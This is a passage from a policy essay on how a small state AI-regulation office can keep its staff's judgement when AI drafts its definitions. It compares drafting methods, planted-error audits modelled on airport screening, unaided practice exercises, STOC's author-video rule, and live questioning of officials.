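Human-first drafting gives officials their own view to compare with the AI's. This seems to have protected the experts in *EduPanel* from most of the AI's errors. But people who have already formed a view may cling to it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave their own opinions more weight than other people's advice. An official who has spent a week on a definition may dismiss a better one from the AI too quickly.

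AI-first drafting is faster, and a good first draft can teach officials things they didn't know. The law students who used AI to synthesise sources at the start did better on the unaided analysis that followed, but using AI for the final revision sometimes made strong memos worse. So writing a definition by hand and then having AI improve it may not be safe.

Staff could get much of the benefit of going first without writing a full draft. Before opening the AI's version, each official could independently rule on five awkward incidents and write a one-sentence reason for each ruling. They would then compare rulings, settle any disagreements and give the AI the results to use in drafting. The official who thinks deception requires a false statement would learn during the comparison that a colleague disagrees.

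Ruling on cases first could take much less staff time than writing definitions by hand. Suppose an important definition takes 60 hours to write by hand, 20 hours if staff rule on cases first, and 12 hours if they start from an AI draft. The office publishes 50 documents a year, and ten of them define an important term. If AI writes every first draft, the documents take 600 hours. If staff write the ten important ones by hand, the total rises to 1,080 hours (10 × 60 + 40 × 12). If they rule on cases first for those ten, it rises to 680 (10 × 20 + 40 × 12). In an office of three people who each work about 1,700 hours a year, the extra work would take up 9 per cent of their time if they write by hand and less than 2 per cent if they rule on cases first.

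Nobody seems to have tested whether ruling on cases first preserves as much judgement as writing by hand. An office could rule on cases first for most documents, since that takes less work, and still write a few entirely by hand as practice.

### Planting errors

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fake, and it records hits and misses for managers.

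Planted threats may also help screeners stay alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Officials who review dozens of good AI drafts in a row may miss a flawed one for a similar reason, although finding a flaw in a definition takes more thought than spotting a tool in an image.

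In the state office, someone outside the review could change New York's 72-hour deadline to 15 days, narrow the definition of deception, or delete the rule on stolen weights. That person would keep a sealed list of the changes and reverse them before publication. Deletions are especially important to include because omissions are hard to notice. Devising subtle errors takes skill and time, but it is good practice for whoever does it.

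A small office would learn little from its own results. If reviewers caught nine of 12 planted errors in a year, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent. The office would need to plant about 80 errors each year to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent between one year and the next. Ten states could plant eight errors each and pool their results, which would show whether reviewers were getting worse overall, but not in which offices.

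Good results on planted errors don't guarantee good results on real ones. American airports had used projected images for years when ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The testing can also lapse. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that the screening agency's data on projected images were incomplete because some airports hadn't submitted their results.

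In an office, the most likely failure is that the planted errors become too easy to spot. Wrong dates take a minute to invent, and catching them makes everyone's score look good. Staff might also warn each other which draft contains the test, or resent spending an afternoon on a colleague's deliberate mistake. If an AI system invents the errors, it may never include the kinds it tends to make itself.

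### Working without AI

Airline pilots practise flying by hand because autopilots do most of their routine flying. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

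The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that the state office should test officials' judgement rather than their prose. Twice a year, each official could get an unfamiliar incident and two hours without AI. They would decide whether developers must report it, give reasons, and suggest a change if the definition gives a bad result. Outsiders would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Answers from earlier years would be mixed in so that the markers can't gradually lower their standards. For three officials, this would take 12 hours a year, plus the marking.

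Officials could also do a similar exercise with AI, and the office could track the two sets of results separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors.

Such exercises become a formality when people know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave pilots emergencies that they regularly practised, including stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when the emergency was presented as it was in training, but many were slower or less consistent when it came as a surprise. Similarly, an office that reused the visa applications every year would learn how well its staff handled those applications, but not whether they could judge unfamiliar ones.

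Managers also have to decide in advance how they will respond to a bad result. They could stop using AI drafts for definitions until results recover, hire someone with the missing skill, or give staff more cases to practise on. If nothing follows, officials will soon treat the two-hour exercise as a waste of time. But if they might lose their jobs over it, they will have good reason to get the questions beforehand.

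### Explaining a paper on video

Computer scientists have begun to test whether people understand work that AI may have produced for them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field, will meet in June 2027 under experimental rules. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers worry that such people could not answer basic questions about their own results.

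Every submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the problem, the main results, the key ideas of the proof and the difficulties. The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but a listed author has to give the talk and should be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The organisers treat a paper as withdrawn if its authors don't upload a video by the deadline. The call for papers also requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the submission. STOC asks authors to disclose substantive use of AI.

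STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours. If the 99 programme committee members split the videos evenly, each would spend six to eight hours watching, not counting the time needed to read proofs.

There is no evidence yet on whether the videos work, since authors will not hear the decisions until February 2027. A recording is also a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author could read out a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step is necessary. Some people who understand their work well are poor speakers or get nervous on camera. But preparing a talk may show some authors that they understand their proof less well than they thought, as writing explanations did for participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments.

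The state office has dozens of documents a year, not 1,665, so it could use live questions instead. Before the office publishes a definition, the official responsible would spend 20 minutes explaining it to someone who had no part in the work. That person would bring two new incidents and ask how the definition applies to each, what the alternatives were, and what would persuade the office to change it. The official would answer without using AI. Similarly, ONR expects an operator to lead the presentation of its safety case.

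Questioning an official about each of the ten important definitions would take two people 20 minutes per document, or less than seven hours of staff time a year, plus the time to prepare the incidents. This test probably takes less staff time than the others and comes closest to what officials have to do when a developer objects. But it is easy to weaken, because a friendly colleague may ask easy questions and an official can memorise an AI's reasons as easily as their own. A questioner from a safety group or another state's regulator would be less likely to accept a vague answer.

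### Is it worth the delay?

Reserving work for people has drawbacks that its supporters can easily underestimate. While the state office debates awkward incidents, developers have no guidance and may fail to report things the office needs to know. DeKalb County spent almost a year on its data-centre rules and then rejected them. AI models also change so quickly that a careful definition can be out of date by the time it appears.

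Rules that people draft may also be worse. Human drafters forget things, get tired and copy from lobbyists. Even definitions that legislators negotiate carefully can have serious gaps, such as California's, which doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. Caputo expects that if models keep improving, institutions designed by AI will probably someday outperform those designed by people. Officials may learn a lot from writing a definition themselves, but that would not make up for a serious accident caused by a gap that an AI would have noticed.

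One reply is that staff can practice drafting even if the office doesn't publish what they write. Staff and an AI could each write a definition, and an outside panel could choose between them without knowing which was which. The office would publish the better one, perhaps with ideas from the other, and could use the panel's choices to see whether staff were falling behind. This answers the objection about quality but not the one about time, because it adds a second draft and a panel.

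For urgent matters, the office could publish AI-drafted guidance that expires after, say, six months. Staff would have to work through the definition themselves before renewing it, and by then they might have some real reports to learn from. A busy office might simply renew the text, so it could require the official who signs the renewal to pass the live questioning first.

Neither arrangement helps an office that is too small to do the work. If three people oversee an entire industry, they may have to choose between an AI's definition that they half understand and no definition. They should probably check what they can and then publish the AI's definition. They could still define one or two important terms themselves and share the testing with other states, but a legislature that wants more than that will have to pay for more staff.
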